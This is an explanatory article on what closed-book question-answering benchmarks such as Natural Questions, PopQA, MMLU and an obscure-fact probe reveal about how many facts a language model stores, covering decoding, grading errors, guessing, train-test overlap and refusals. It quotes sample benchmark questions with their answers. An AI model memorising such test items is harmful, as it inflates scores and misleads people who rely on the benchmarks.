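# Question-answering benchmarks as measures of what language models know

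## How a language model is scored on Natural Questions, PopQA and MMLU

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Natural Questions, PopQA and MMLU are well-known examples. Researchers give the questions to a language model (a program that continues text), compare its output with the key, and report the percentage of right answers as the model's accuracy. Accuracy depends on more than how much the model knows. *Beyond Perplexity* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) says that such benchmarks "conflate knowledge with retrieval, decoding, and reasoning strategies". A model that scores 60% therefore may not hold more facts than one that scores 40%, although people often read the scores that way.

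### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters (or weights) are the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model. A training program sets these numbers by going through a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. If the text says in enough places that some actor comes from Sarajevo, the model holds that fact only as adjustments that make "Sarajevo" more likely after the actor's name. A fact held this way is a stored fact, even if the model cannot produce it when asked.

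Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding, the simplest kind, picks the most likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs.

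Greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.45, "New York" 0.30 and "New Orleans" 0.25. The first token "New" then has a probability of 0.55, so greedy decoding picks it over "Boston". It continues with "York" and returns "New York", even though "Boston" is the more probable answer.

One can also grade a model without any decoding. In likelihood scoring the tester supplies the candidate answers and checks which of them the model makes most probable. For a question q and an answer made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the usual quantity is

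log p(answer | q) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁).

Every term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones unless the tester corrects for length. A more fundamental difference is that a model has to recall "Sarajevo" to generate it from the question alone, but only has to recognize it when it is among the candidates, which is usually easier.

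### Natural Questions

Natural Questions began as a test of reading. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) started with queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They kept those of eight words or more that looked like questions and returned a Wikipedia page in the top five results. An annotator was given each question with its page and marked the passage that answered it and, where possible, a short answer of a few words within that passage. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the page was the article on Booth and the short answer was "jet-black". Annotators found a short answer, or a yes or no, for 36% of the questions. The public release has 307,373 questions for training, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing.

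The system being tested also received the page and had to find the answer there or report that the page had none. A system whose parameters held no information about Booth could get full marks on the question about his hair, because the answer, "jet-black", was on the page. The dataset's creators wanted training data and a demanding test of language understanding, not a count of memorised facts.

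The change came in two stages. First, *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) removed the pages supplied with the questions. It kept only questions with short answers and dropped answers of more than five tokens, which left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. The paper's system was still open-book, because it searched Wikipedia, split into more than 13 million passages.

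Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) then removed the search too, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They gave T5, a Google model, only the question, and named the task "closed-book question answering", after exams taken without notes. They fine-tuned each T5 model on the benchmark's training questions, then decoded greedily. Accuracy rose from 25.9% for a model with 220 million parameters to 32.6% for one with 11 billion. Their best version, which had extra training in filling in blanked-out names and dates, reached 35.2%, slightly above the 33.3% of Lee and colleagues' system, which could search all of Wikipedia. That result did much to make the benchmark look like a measure of stored facts.

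The metric for both is exact match. A program lowercases the model's answer and the reference answers, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and marks the answer correct if it is identical to any reference. Having several references can make the test lenient. In the version without documents, for example, "Ringo Starr" alone counts as a fully correct answer to a question asking who the members of the Beatles are.

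By 2025 Natural Questions no longer distinguished between the strongest models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) offered a harder closed-book set of 1,000 questions, mostly on obscure facts. It filtered these from the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA to remove near-duplicates and faulty answer keys. The model being tested has no search tool, and a second language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

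### PopQA

Questions from a search engine tend to be about famous subjects, and their free wording makes them hard to sort by type of fact. Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA to avoid both problems in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They wanted to find out which facts a model can supply from its parameters and which it needs documents for.

PopQA contains about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The questions cover 16 relations, including occupation, director, capital and place of birth, with one question template for each. For example, the triple linking the actor Zijah Sokolović to Sarajevo by the relation "place of birth" becomes "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" Each question is labeled with the monthly page views of its subject's Wikipedia article, as a proxy for how often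 the web mentions the subject. Models tended to be more accurate on questions about more popular subjects.

Grading is looser than exact match, since a response counts as correct if it contains an acceptable answer. Under this rule GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, scored 35% closed-book.

### MMLU

The third benchmark, MMLU, resembles a school exam and takes much of its material from exams. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students gather 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. Each question has four options. A typical anatomy question is about the embryonic origin of the hyoid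 bone, a small bone in the neck. The options are the first pharyngeal arch, the first and second arches, the second arch, and the second and third arches. The correct answer is the second and third arches.

The stated aim of MMLU was to measure knowledge that models acquire in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, but Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to test problem solving. In one elementary mathematics item, for example, 30 basketball players are split into teams of five, and the model must identify the correct way to find the number of teams. This requires no facts about the world. The hyoid item, by contrast, is almost entirely factual, and the MMLU score averages over both kinds.

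To score GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a prompt that names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, gives the new question with its options, and ends where the answer should go. They then compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable as the model's choice. This is likelihood scoring applied to the letters rather than the text of the options, so a model has to favour the right option and also connect it with its letter. A model that cannot make this connection will score about 25%, even if it knows the subject well.

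Random guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while versions with up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance level.

Later models closed most of that gap, and their scores were then close together. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, most leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%, and GPT-4o scored 87.4%. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected that faulty questions were limiting scores, and responded with a generally harder set of 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each (9.47 on average). On this set, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program extracts the chosen letter from the text.

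The most comparable 2026 scores are on variants of MMLU. A reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, posted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, lists 93.2% on GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an outside evaluation, reports that the model scored 91.5% on MMLU-Pro in June, the highest score at the time. The model has since dropped to third of 138 on Vals AI's leaderboard. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had led the same benchmark with 72.6%. At scores this high, faulty questions may contribute as much as differences between the models to a gap of a point or two at the top.

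### From the question to the mark

Suppose a tester asks a model where Sokolović was born, closed-book, meaning without any reference text. The model can have stored the birthplace only if its training text contained it and training left a trace of it in the parameters. Researchers can't look the birthplace up in the parameters, so they infer storage by testing the model's behaviour or its internal workings, and what counts as "stored" depends on the test they choose.

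The wording of the question then has to elicit the fact. A wrong answer reveals little about whether this step failed. One MMLU question was how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, and GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, but 23 is the number of pairs, so the model's parameters evidently held something true about human chromosomes. The answer scores zero whether the parameters also held 46 and the prompt failed to elicit it, or they did not hold it at all.

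The decoding method also affects the score, even though it doesn't change the model's parameters. Suppose the correct answer is "Sarajevo", and the model gives it a probability of 0.45 and "Belgrade" 0.30, with the rest spread over other cities. Greedy decoding is then right every time, and sampling is right 45% of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, greedy decoding is always wrong, while sampling is still right about 30% of the time.

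A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. Sokolović's surname suggests the former Yugoslavia, which has only a handful of large cities, so guessing one of them has a reasonable chance of being right. Mallen and colleagues found that similar guesses work across whole relations. A person's name often gives away their nationality, and when asked for something's colour, models tend to say "red" because it is a common answer. In EntityQuestions, a similar dataset, the question sometimes contains the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. When a question lists four options, a model can improve its chances further by ruling out the implausible ones.

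GPT-3 answered "Zijah Sokolović was born in Sarajevo". PopQA's rule accepts this answer, but exact match would reject it because the sentence is not identical to "Sarajevo". PopQA's rule would also accept "Sarajevo or Belgrade" but reject "the capital of Bosnia". Its answer key is only as complete as Wikidata. For the producer of the film *The Faculty*, the key lists Robert Rodriguez but omits Elizabeth Avellan, so an answer naming both passed, while one naming only Avellan failed.

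Roberts and colleagues measured how often such things happen under exact match. They read 150 T5 answers to Natural Questions that the program had marked wrong:

| What they found | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 93 | "confetti" for what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch |
| Right, in other words | 20 | an actress's full name where the key has "kate mulgrew" |
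| Right, but missing from the key | 20 | Kennedy Space Center's launch complex where the key has "florida" |
| Unanswerable without a date or source | 17 | the secretary of state for Northern Ireland |

After the researchers allowed for these errors and left out the unanswerable questions, T5's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with automatic scores in the mid-thirties. The sample is small and the people who tested the model also judged its answers, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. It arose because exact match, which suited systems that copied answers from a document, was carried over to closed-book models, which compose their own.

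A language model grader handles paraphrased answers better, but it can grade the same answer inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark the same answers ten times and examined those whose grades varied. One question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The answer key gave 200, and the answer being graded was three per minute, or 180 per hour. The researchers now include an acceptable range in the key for numerical questions.

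The SimpleQA Verified score also depends on how often a model declines to answer. If C is the share of all questions that a model gets right and A is the share that it attempts, the score is the harmonic mean of C and C/A, which simplifies to 2C/(1 + A). A model that attempts every question and gets half right scores 50%. A model that gets the same half right but declines to answer 40% of the questions scores 2 × 0.5/1.6, or 62.5%. Both models give the same number of correct answers, so the difference in their scores is a reward for caution.

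Multiple-choice scoring avoids the problem of correct answers being worded differently from the key, but the key itself can still be wrong. When Wang and colleagues assembled MMLU-Pro, experts reviewed the questions taken from MMLU and found 350 with a wrong answer in the key. If the MMLU-Pro scoring program can't find an answer letter in the model's text, it picks an option at random, so a response with no recognizable answer can still be marked correct by chance.

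### Recall and document retrieval

"Retrieval" has two meanings in this literature. Roberts and colleagues use it for recall, in which T5 draws information from its parameters. Most engineers use it for document retrieval, in which a search program finds outside text and gives it to the model along with the question. The two can lead to different answers. GPT-3 got Sokolović's birthplace right closed-book, without outside text, but answered Orahovac when a search program supplied an article about Ali Sokol, a lung doctor from Orahovac. Across PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found that retrieved text made a correct answer wrong on 10% of the questions and corrected a wrong answer on 17%.

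Later systems gain much more from search. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (Zhao, Yu and Xu, 2025) compared two systems built on the same 3-billion-parameter model. One was trained to reason without search, and its exact-match accuracy was 21.0% on Natural Questions and 17.1% on PopQA. The other was trained to send several queries to a copy of Wikipedia while another model condensed the results, and it reached 44.6% and 45.6%. Because the second system could consult documents, its scores don't show that its parameters hold more than twice as many facts. To interpret a Natural Questions score as a measure of knowledge, one needs to know whether the model had access to documents.

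### Two models with the same score

A simplified formula, meant only as an illustration, shows why even a clean closed-book score is ambiguous. Let s be the share of the tested facts that a model has stored, r the share of those that it recalls, and g its success rate when it has to guess at the rest. If decoding and grading never go wrong,

accuracy = s·r + (1 − s·r)·g.

Take one model that has stored nearly everything but recalls it poorly, and another that has stored much less but recalls it well.

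| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored (s) | 90% | 60% |
| Stored facts recalled (r) | 60% | 90% |
| Questions answered by recall (s·r) | 54% | 54% |
| Fact stored but not recalled | 36% | 6% |
| Fact not stored | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy if guessing always fails (g = 0) | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy with blind guesses among four options (g = 0.25) | 65.5% | 65.5% |

Model A stores 50% more facts than Model B, but none of the accuracy figures in the table show this. The difference matters a lot in practice, because Model B needs to learn more facts, while Model A mostly needs a better way to recall those it already stores.

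Exam boards have long corrected multiple-choice marks for guessing, and the same correction works here. It subtracts the chance rate from the score and divides by one minus the chance rate, which gives (0.655 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.54. This assumes that the guesses are blind. If both models could always rule out two of the four options, g would be 0.5, accuracy would be 77%, and the correction would return about 69%, well above the true 54%. The problem would be smaller with ten options, because blind guessing would then add only 4.6 points. But even a perfect correction recovers only the product s·r, so it can't distinguish a model with s = 0.9 and r = 0.6 from one with s = 0.6 and r = 0.9.

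## The view that accuracy measures stored knowledge

On the simplest reading, a closed-book score is a count of stored facts. If a model answers 40% of a set of factual questions correctly, its parameters hold about 40% of those facts, and each wrong answer marks a missing fact. In the formula accuracy = s·r + (1 − s·r)·g, this means that r, the share of stored facts that the model recalls, is close to 1 and g, its success rate at guessing, is close to 0, so accuracy is roughly equal to s, the share of facts stored. A weaker version of the view allows r to be below 1 if it is about the same for every model. Accuracy would then understate what each model holds but would still rank the models correctly.

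### Giving the model only the question

The view owes much to an early test called LAMA. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing word of a sentence expressing that fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". The researchers made most of these sentences from Wikidata facts, using one handwritten template per relation. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank and scored a point if it put the right word first. The test used only single-token answers because decoding longer ones involves settings that, in the paper's words, "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure".

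The best performer was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters that had learned to fill in words blanked out of Wikipedia and books. It got 32.3% of 34,039 Wikidata facts right. A conventional fact-extraction program scored only 33.8%, even though it received sentences stating the facts and generous help with matching names. But always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%, so guessing could explain much of BERT-large's total. The results for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" are more persuasive, because BERT-large scored 74.5% on them and the most common answer is right only 1.8% of the time. That score is hard to explain unless the model's parameters held most of those facts.

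Roberts and colleagues extended the idea from blanks to real questions. Their argument for the closed-book design is short: a model that receives only the question has to "look up information" in its parameters, so its score shows how much it has stored there. They tested T5 on Natural Questions and on two similar sets, WebQuestions (web queries) and TriviaQA (questions from quiz leagues). The scores, in percent, are now mainly of historical interest:

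| T5 model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Accuracy rises with every increase in size, as expected if larger models can store more facts. The result in the last row is harder to interpret, because the extra training raised the TriviaQA score by ten points without adding any parameters. The model may have learned new facts, or it may have practiced producing names and dates it had already stored, and the closed-book design doesn't show which.

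### Popular facts and larger models

If models store facts because their training text repeats them, they should do better on facts that the text repeats more often. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that Kandpal and colleagues found this on Natural Questions, where accuracy was higher when the subject of the question and its answer appeared together more often in the pretraining text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that in Kandpal and colleagues' results for BLOOM, a family of open models, accuracy on rare facts also rose with model size, almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.98).

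PopQA shows how the two effects combine. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues tested ten models ranging from 1.3 billion parameters to the size of GPT-3. Larger models did better overall, but most of the gain came from popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%. Popularity and accuracy were also more strongly correlated in larger models, at about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo.

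The exceptions support the storage view, because popularity mattered most where answers were hardest to guess. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and popularity made no visible difference, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name. On questions about who directed a film, which the title seldom indicates, accuracy rose steadily with popularity.

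A subject's popularity raises accuracy more for some facts about it than for others. Li compared questions about the name of a place or institution with questions about its founding year. For obscure ones, models gave the name 30% of the time and the year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. A famous bridge's name appears in every text about it, but its opening year appears in only a few. One would therefore expect the wider gap for prominent subjects if each fact must itself be repeated to be stored. But repetition might also make a stored fact easier to recall, in which case popularity raises r as well as s.

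### How many facts a parameter can hold

There is also a theoretical reason to expect factual knowledge to depend on size. Suppose that a museum was founded in some year between 1500 and 2025. Identifying the year among roughly 500 possibilities takes about log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits of information, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. No clever method of reasoning can supply those bits if nothing else the model knows implies the year. If a model has N parameters that can each hold b bits, and F such facts take h bits each, then

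N·b ≥ F·h, so N ≥ F·h/b.

Li takes b, the number of bits a model stores per parameter, to be between 2 and 4, based on two studies. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 from models trained on invented facts, and Morris and colleagues later estimated 3.6 with a different method. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, note that the first estimate falls to 1.4 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store about 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else.

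Under this bound, a model that knows a great many independent facts must be large, but a large model may know few if its training text did not contain them. The bound is also of little use when applied to a benchmark alone. At 9 bits each, the answers to 1,400 questions total 12,600 bits, which about 6,300 parameters could hold. The score is evidence of a model's capacity only because the questions are a sample from a much larger set of equally obscure facts. Even in theory, then, using a score to estimate how much a model stores requires statistical inference.

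### Li's test of obscure facts

The best modern case for the view is a test that Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, first published in April 2026 and later revised. It was meant to estimate how many parameters closed models have from how many obscure facts they can state. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, one in the third tier asks when Hunan Normal University was founded (1938), and one in the seventh asks what the Bolshaya Khopa river in Russia flows into (the Soyana).

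Li sorted the questions with six "landmark" models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it, and questions that none of them could answer went into a seventh tier. Li left out questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as arithmetic on dates. Another 345 questions ask for a computer scientist's field of research together with a paper, system, institution or co-author. A model that gets only the field right, by guessing a common one, earns half a mark. A second language model grades the answers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and the final score is the average over the seven tiers. Li later dropped 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

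For 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). To check it, Li left out one model at a time, refitted the line to the rest and used it to estimate the missing model's size. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which corresponds to an estimated size of about 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

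Some of this regularity comes from how the test was built. The five open landmarks are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and each tier has equal weight. If every landmark answered all the questions up to its tier and none beyond, scores would rise by one seventh per landmark, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, which is close to the slope Li found. But the test's construction doesn't explain why dozens of other models, from 19 developers with different training data, fall near the same line. This is what one would expect if size limits how many facts a model can store.

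Mixture-of-experts models offer a further check because they use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. If accuracy depended mainly on the amount of computation, the number of active parameters should predict it better than the total. Li found the opposite, with an R² of 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones, though these figures exaggerate the difference. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that active parameter counts fall in a narrow range, which lowers R², and that in the first version of the study, size estimates based on them were only about 13% worse.

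Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer ones did better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it was not clearly different from zero. Other researchers had proposed a "densing law", under which the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves about every 3.5 months. If this law had held here, accuracy would have risen by about 1.29 points a month.

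Li then ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Benchmark | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) | R² with size | R² of Li's test on the same models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.99 | 0.520 | 0.903 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.689 | 0.900 | 25 |
| MMLU | 0.58 | 0.705 | 0.886 | 30 |
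| SimpleQA | 0.03 | 0.904 | 0.991 | 10 |

Developers don't all test their models in the same way, which may explain some of the looser fits, and ten models is a small sample for SimpleQA. Still, the order makes sense, because scores at a fixed model size have risen more on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning. MMLU scores rose about seven points a year at fixed size, so they can't be a simple count of stored facts. The storage view is much more plausible for short factual questions like SimpleQA's.

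The flat trend is also evidence about recall. Developers changed their training methods a great deal between 2023 and 2026. If models had been failing to recall many of their stored facts, and the new methods had improved this, accuracy on obscure facts should have risen at every model size. It barely moved, so either the models already recalled most of what they had stored, or their recall was poor and the new methods barely improved it.

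### An independent check

Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of the study, and the result about time held in every variation they tried. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the open landmarks, and left out models that produced reasoning before their answers. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero throughout.

The size estimates proved unreliable. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer but raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the description in the text. This favoured small models, which guess wildly on hard questions, and so flattened the line and raised the estimates for the best models. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed this floor and 131 doubtful questions, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, though they did not trust the new figure either.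 In a reply, Li said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version, which has no penalty for wrong answers, puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion.

The relation between model size and factual accuracy is fairly robust, but estimates of a model's parameter count from its score are not. Estimates of how many facts a model stores need the same caution, and they cannot be checked against a known figure, as parameter estimates can for open models.

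### The practical argument

Another defence of the view works even if r is not close to 1. For someone who asks a model for a birthplace, a model that has stored the birthplace but fails to recall it is no more useful than one that never stored it. If "knows" means "can answer when asked", accuracy measures knowledge directly, apart from guesses and grading errors.

LAMA uses a definition of this kind. Petroni and colleagues found that a different template sometimes drew out a fact that their own had missed, so they concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what models know. They defended using a single template by comparison with an ordinary database. If the database stores a relation as "works-for", a user who asks for "is-working-for" gets nothing, and the database's accuracy for that query is zero.

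Accuracy is useful for choosing a model to answer questions, but less helpful to a developer who wants to improve one. When a model fails to state a fact, it has failed only under the test's conditions. A user who rephrases the question or switches on thinking, the text that some models generate before their final answer, may still get the fact.

### From the average to the single answer

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, shows how much test conditions can affect accuracy. In Li's test it scored 60.1% without thinking and 77.3% with it, on the same parameters. Estimating its size from the first score gives 181 billion parameters, and from the second, 2.2 trillion. In the fifth tier, thinking raised its accuracy from 34% to 84%. Without thinking, it had given wrong answers to only 2% of those questions, so nearly all of its failures were refusals. Some of the extra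 correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but most of these facts must have been in the parameters when the model refused to answer. This is an extreme case. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 points, and 12 pairs showed no gain.

Refusals lower other scores too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. The newer model may have stored fewer facts, but a change in its willingness to answer more likely explains most of the gap. Li treats the size estimates for such models as lower bounds and excluded models that refused excessively from the 93 used to fit the line. That is reasonable for estimating size, but it means the close fit describes a group from which some of the clearest exceptions had been removed.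 For the 100 models in the analysis of time, size accounted for 81% of the variation rather than 91%.

Correct answers can also overstate how much a model has stored. SmolLM2-360M, with 362 million parameters, scored 18% in the seventh tier, which covers the most obscure facts, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. The small model is very unlikely to have stored almost as many of these facts as GPT-5.5. Half the questions in that tier are about computer scientists, and the half marks given for naming the right field may have raised the small model's score.

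Even without such cases, a good fit between accuracy and number of parameters across models would not show that each wrong answer means the model lacks that fact. If every model recalled only 60% of its stored facts, as Model A did in the earlier example, the fit would be just as close as if recall were perfect. Yet most of Model A's wrong answers were about facts it had stored. The fit supports the weaker version of the view, in which r is similar across models, but doesn't show how large r is.

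Li's selection of questions makes this harder still to judge. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one missed, which removed about 15% of the candidates. Li reasoned that this pattern usually indicates an ambiguous question or a grading error, and often it probably does. But the same pattern would appear if the larger model had stored the fact and failed to recall it. The filter therefore removed some of the questions most likely to provide evidence against the storage view, along with the faulty ones.

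## The view that accuracy overstates stored knowledge

Some correct answers do not come from recall. Their number depends largely on g, the model's success rate when it has to guess. If g were the rate of blind guessing, the usual correction for guessing would remove them from the score. Those who think that accuracy overstates knowledge argue that g is often well above that rate and hard to estimate. Training data may contain the test questions, answers to questions of the same type tend to repeat, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice question can give away the right one.

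### Test questions that repeat training questions

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on the training questions of Natural Questions before testing it. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked how much the test questions repeat the training questions. Using a program, they found that 63.6% of the test questions have an answer that also appears in the training set. Three annotators then checked 1,000 test questions and found that 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 overlapping pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. The dataset's creators had removed exact duplicates and split the questions at random, so near-duplicates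 could still end up in both sets.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each kind of test question. The figures are exact-match accuracy in percent:

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, a smaller model, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
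| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

The copying program's only source of facts is the training set, yet it did slightly better than BART. T5 did much better than both, but weighting its scores by the size of each group implies that about 70% of its correct answers were to questions with a paraphrase in the training set.

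Fine-tuning did store these facts in T5's parameters, but only because they were in the benchmark, so T5's 77.2% on such questions doesn't show how many other facts it holds. The 9.4% in the last column probably understates T5's knowledge, because the questions in that group tend to have more obscure answers. As Lewis and colleagues point out, common answers such as countries and public figures usually appear somewhere in the training set, which excludes them from the last group.

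Testers now usually prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it on the benchmark, so this problem has become less common. It can still occur if the model's pretraining text includes a copy of the dataset.

### Guessing from a template

Templates create a different problem, because the answers to questions built from the same template are unevenly distributed. Training examples can therefore reveal which answers are common, even if they share no facts with the test. Petroni and colleagues' LAMA test had no training set, but later researchers collected one from Wikidata to search for prompts that draw out more facts. They left out every fact in LAMA, which seemed safe because knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born.

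Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that it was not safe. They fitted two very simple programs, neither of them a language model, to the training facts. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and got 17.3% of LAMA right. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers and got 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

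They also randomized all of BERT's parameters, which erased whatever facts it held, and then tuned prompts on the training facts. Some of the tuned prompts still produced correct answers. That information must have come from the tuning, so a tuned prompt can raise a score by adding facts as well as by drawing out stored ones.

To see how much this mattered, Zhong and colleagues called a LAMA fact "easy" if the Naive Bayes program or either of two partly or wholly randomized BERT models could predict it after training. About 31% of the facts were easy. With handwritten prompts, normal BERT scored 41.5% on the easy facts and 24.3% on the hard ones. The best tuned prompts raised these scores to 75.6% and 33.0%, so the gain was larger on the easy facts, which can be guessed. The 24.3% is still good evidence that BERT had stored facts, because nobody had tuned the handwritten prompts on any facts.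 BERT may well have stored some of the easy facts too, so it would be wrong to discount them all.

Handwritten prompts also have a bias. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao, Lin and colleagues built a second version of LAMA with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new version. The five most common answers to each relation covered only 8% of the questions in the new version, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%, not much less than on LAMA. Its predictions also followed a similar distribution when the researchers hid the subject and left only "was born in" between two blanks.

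In one of their examples, which tested where people had worked, the obvious template "x used to work in y" gave 11% accuracy. The template "x was born in y" gave 40%, although it expresses the wrong relation, because the cities that BERT favours after "born in" happen to match the answer key better. Lost guesses don't explain all of the fall from 30.4% to 16.5%, however, because giving every answer equal weight also brings in more obscure places, and BERT is less likely to have stored facts about those.

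These experiments used BERT, but later models guess in similar ways. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models sentences about people with invented names, about whom the models can't have stored any facts. The models still often ranked the same answer among their top three for at least five different wordings of a sentence, and the researchers collected more than 8,000 such cases for each model. A model can therefore give consistent answers across paraphrases, which look like a sign of knowledge, by guessing from how a name sounds.

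Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which other researchers had used as examples of facts it knows. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on clues such as names, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorised. These are estimates, because the presence of a clue doesn't prove that the model used it. For example, a model could guess from Astrid Lindgren's name that she was born in Sweden, but she is also famous enough for it to have stored that fact.

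### Does PopQA have the same problem?

PopQA's questions also come from templates, so some of its answers should be guessable. One way to sort them is with a classification used in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), which covers the 24 relations in the similar EntityQuestions dataset. It groups relations by whether they have many possible answers and whether the kind of answer required is clear. Only four relations meet both conditions: the company that makes a product, a musician's record label, a book's author and a person's spouse. PopQA includes only one of these, authorship.

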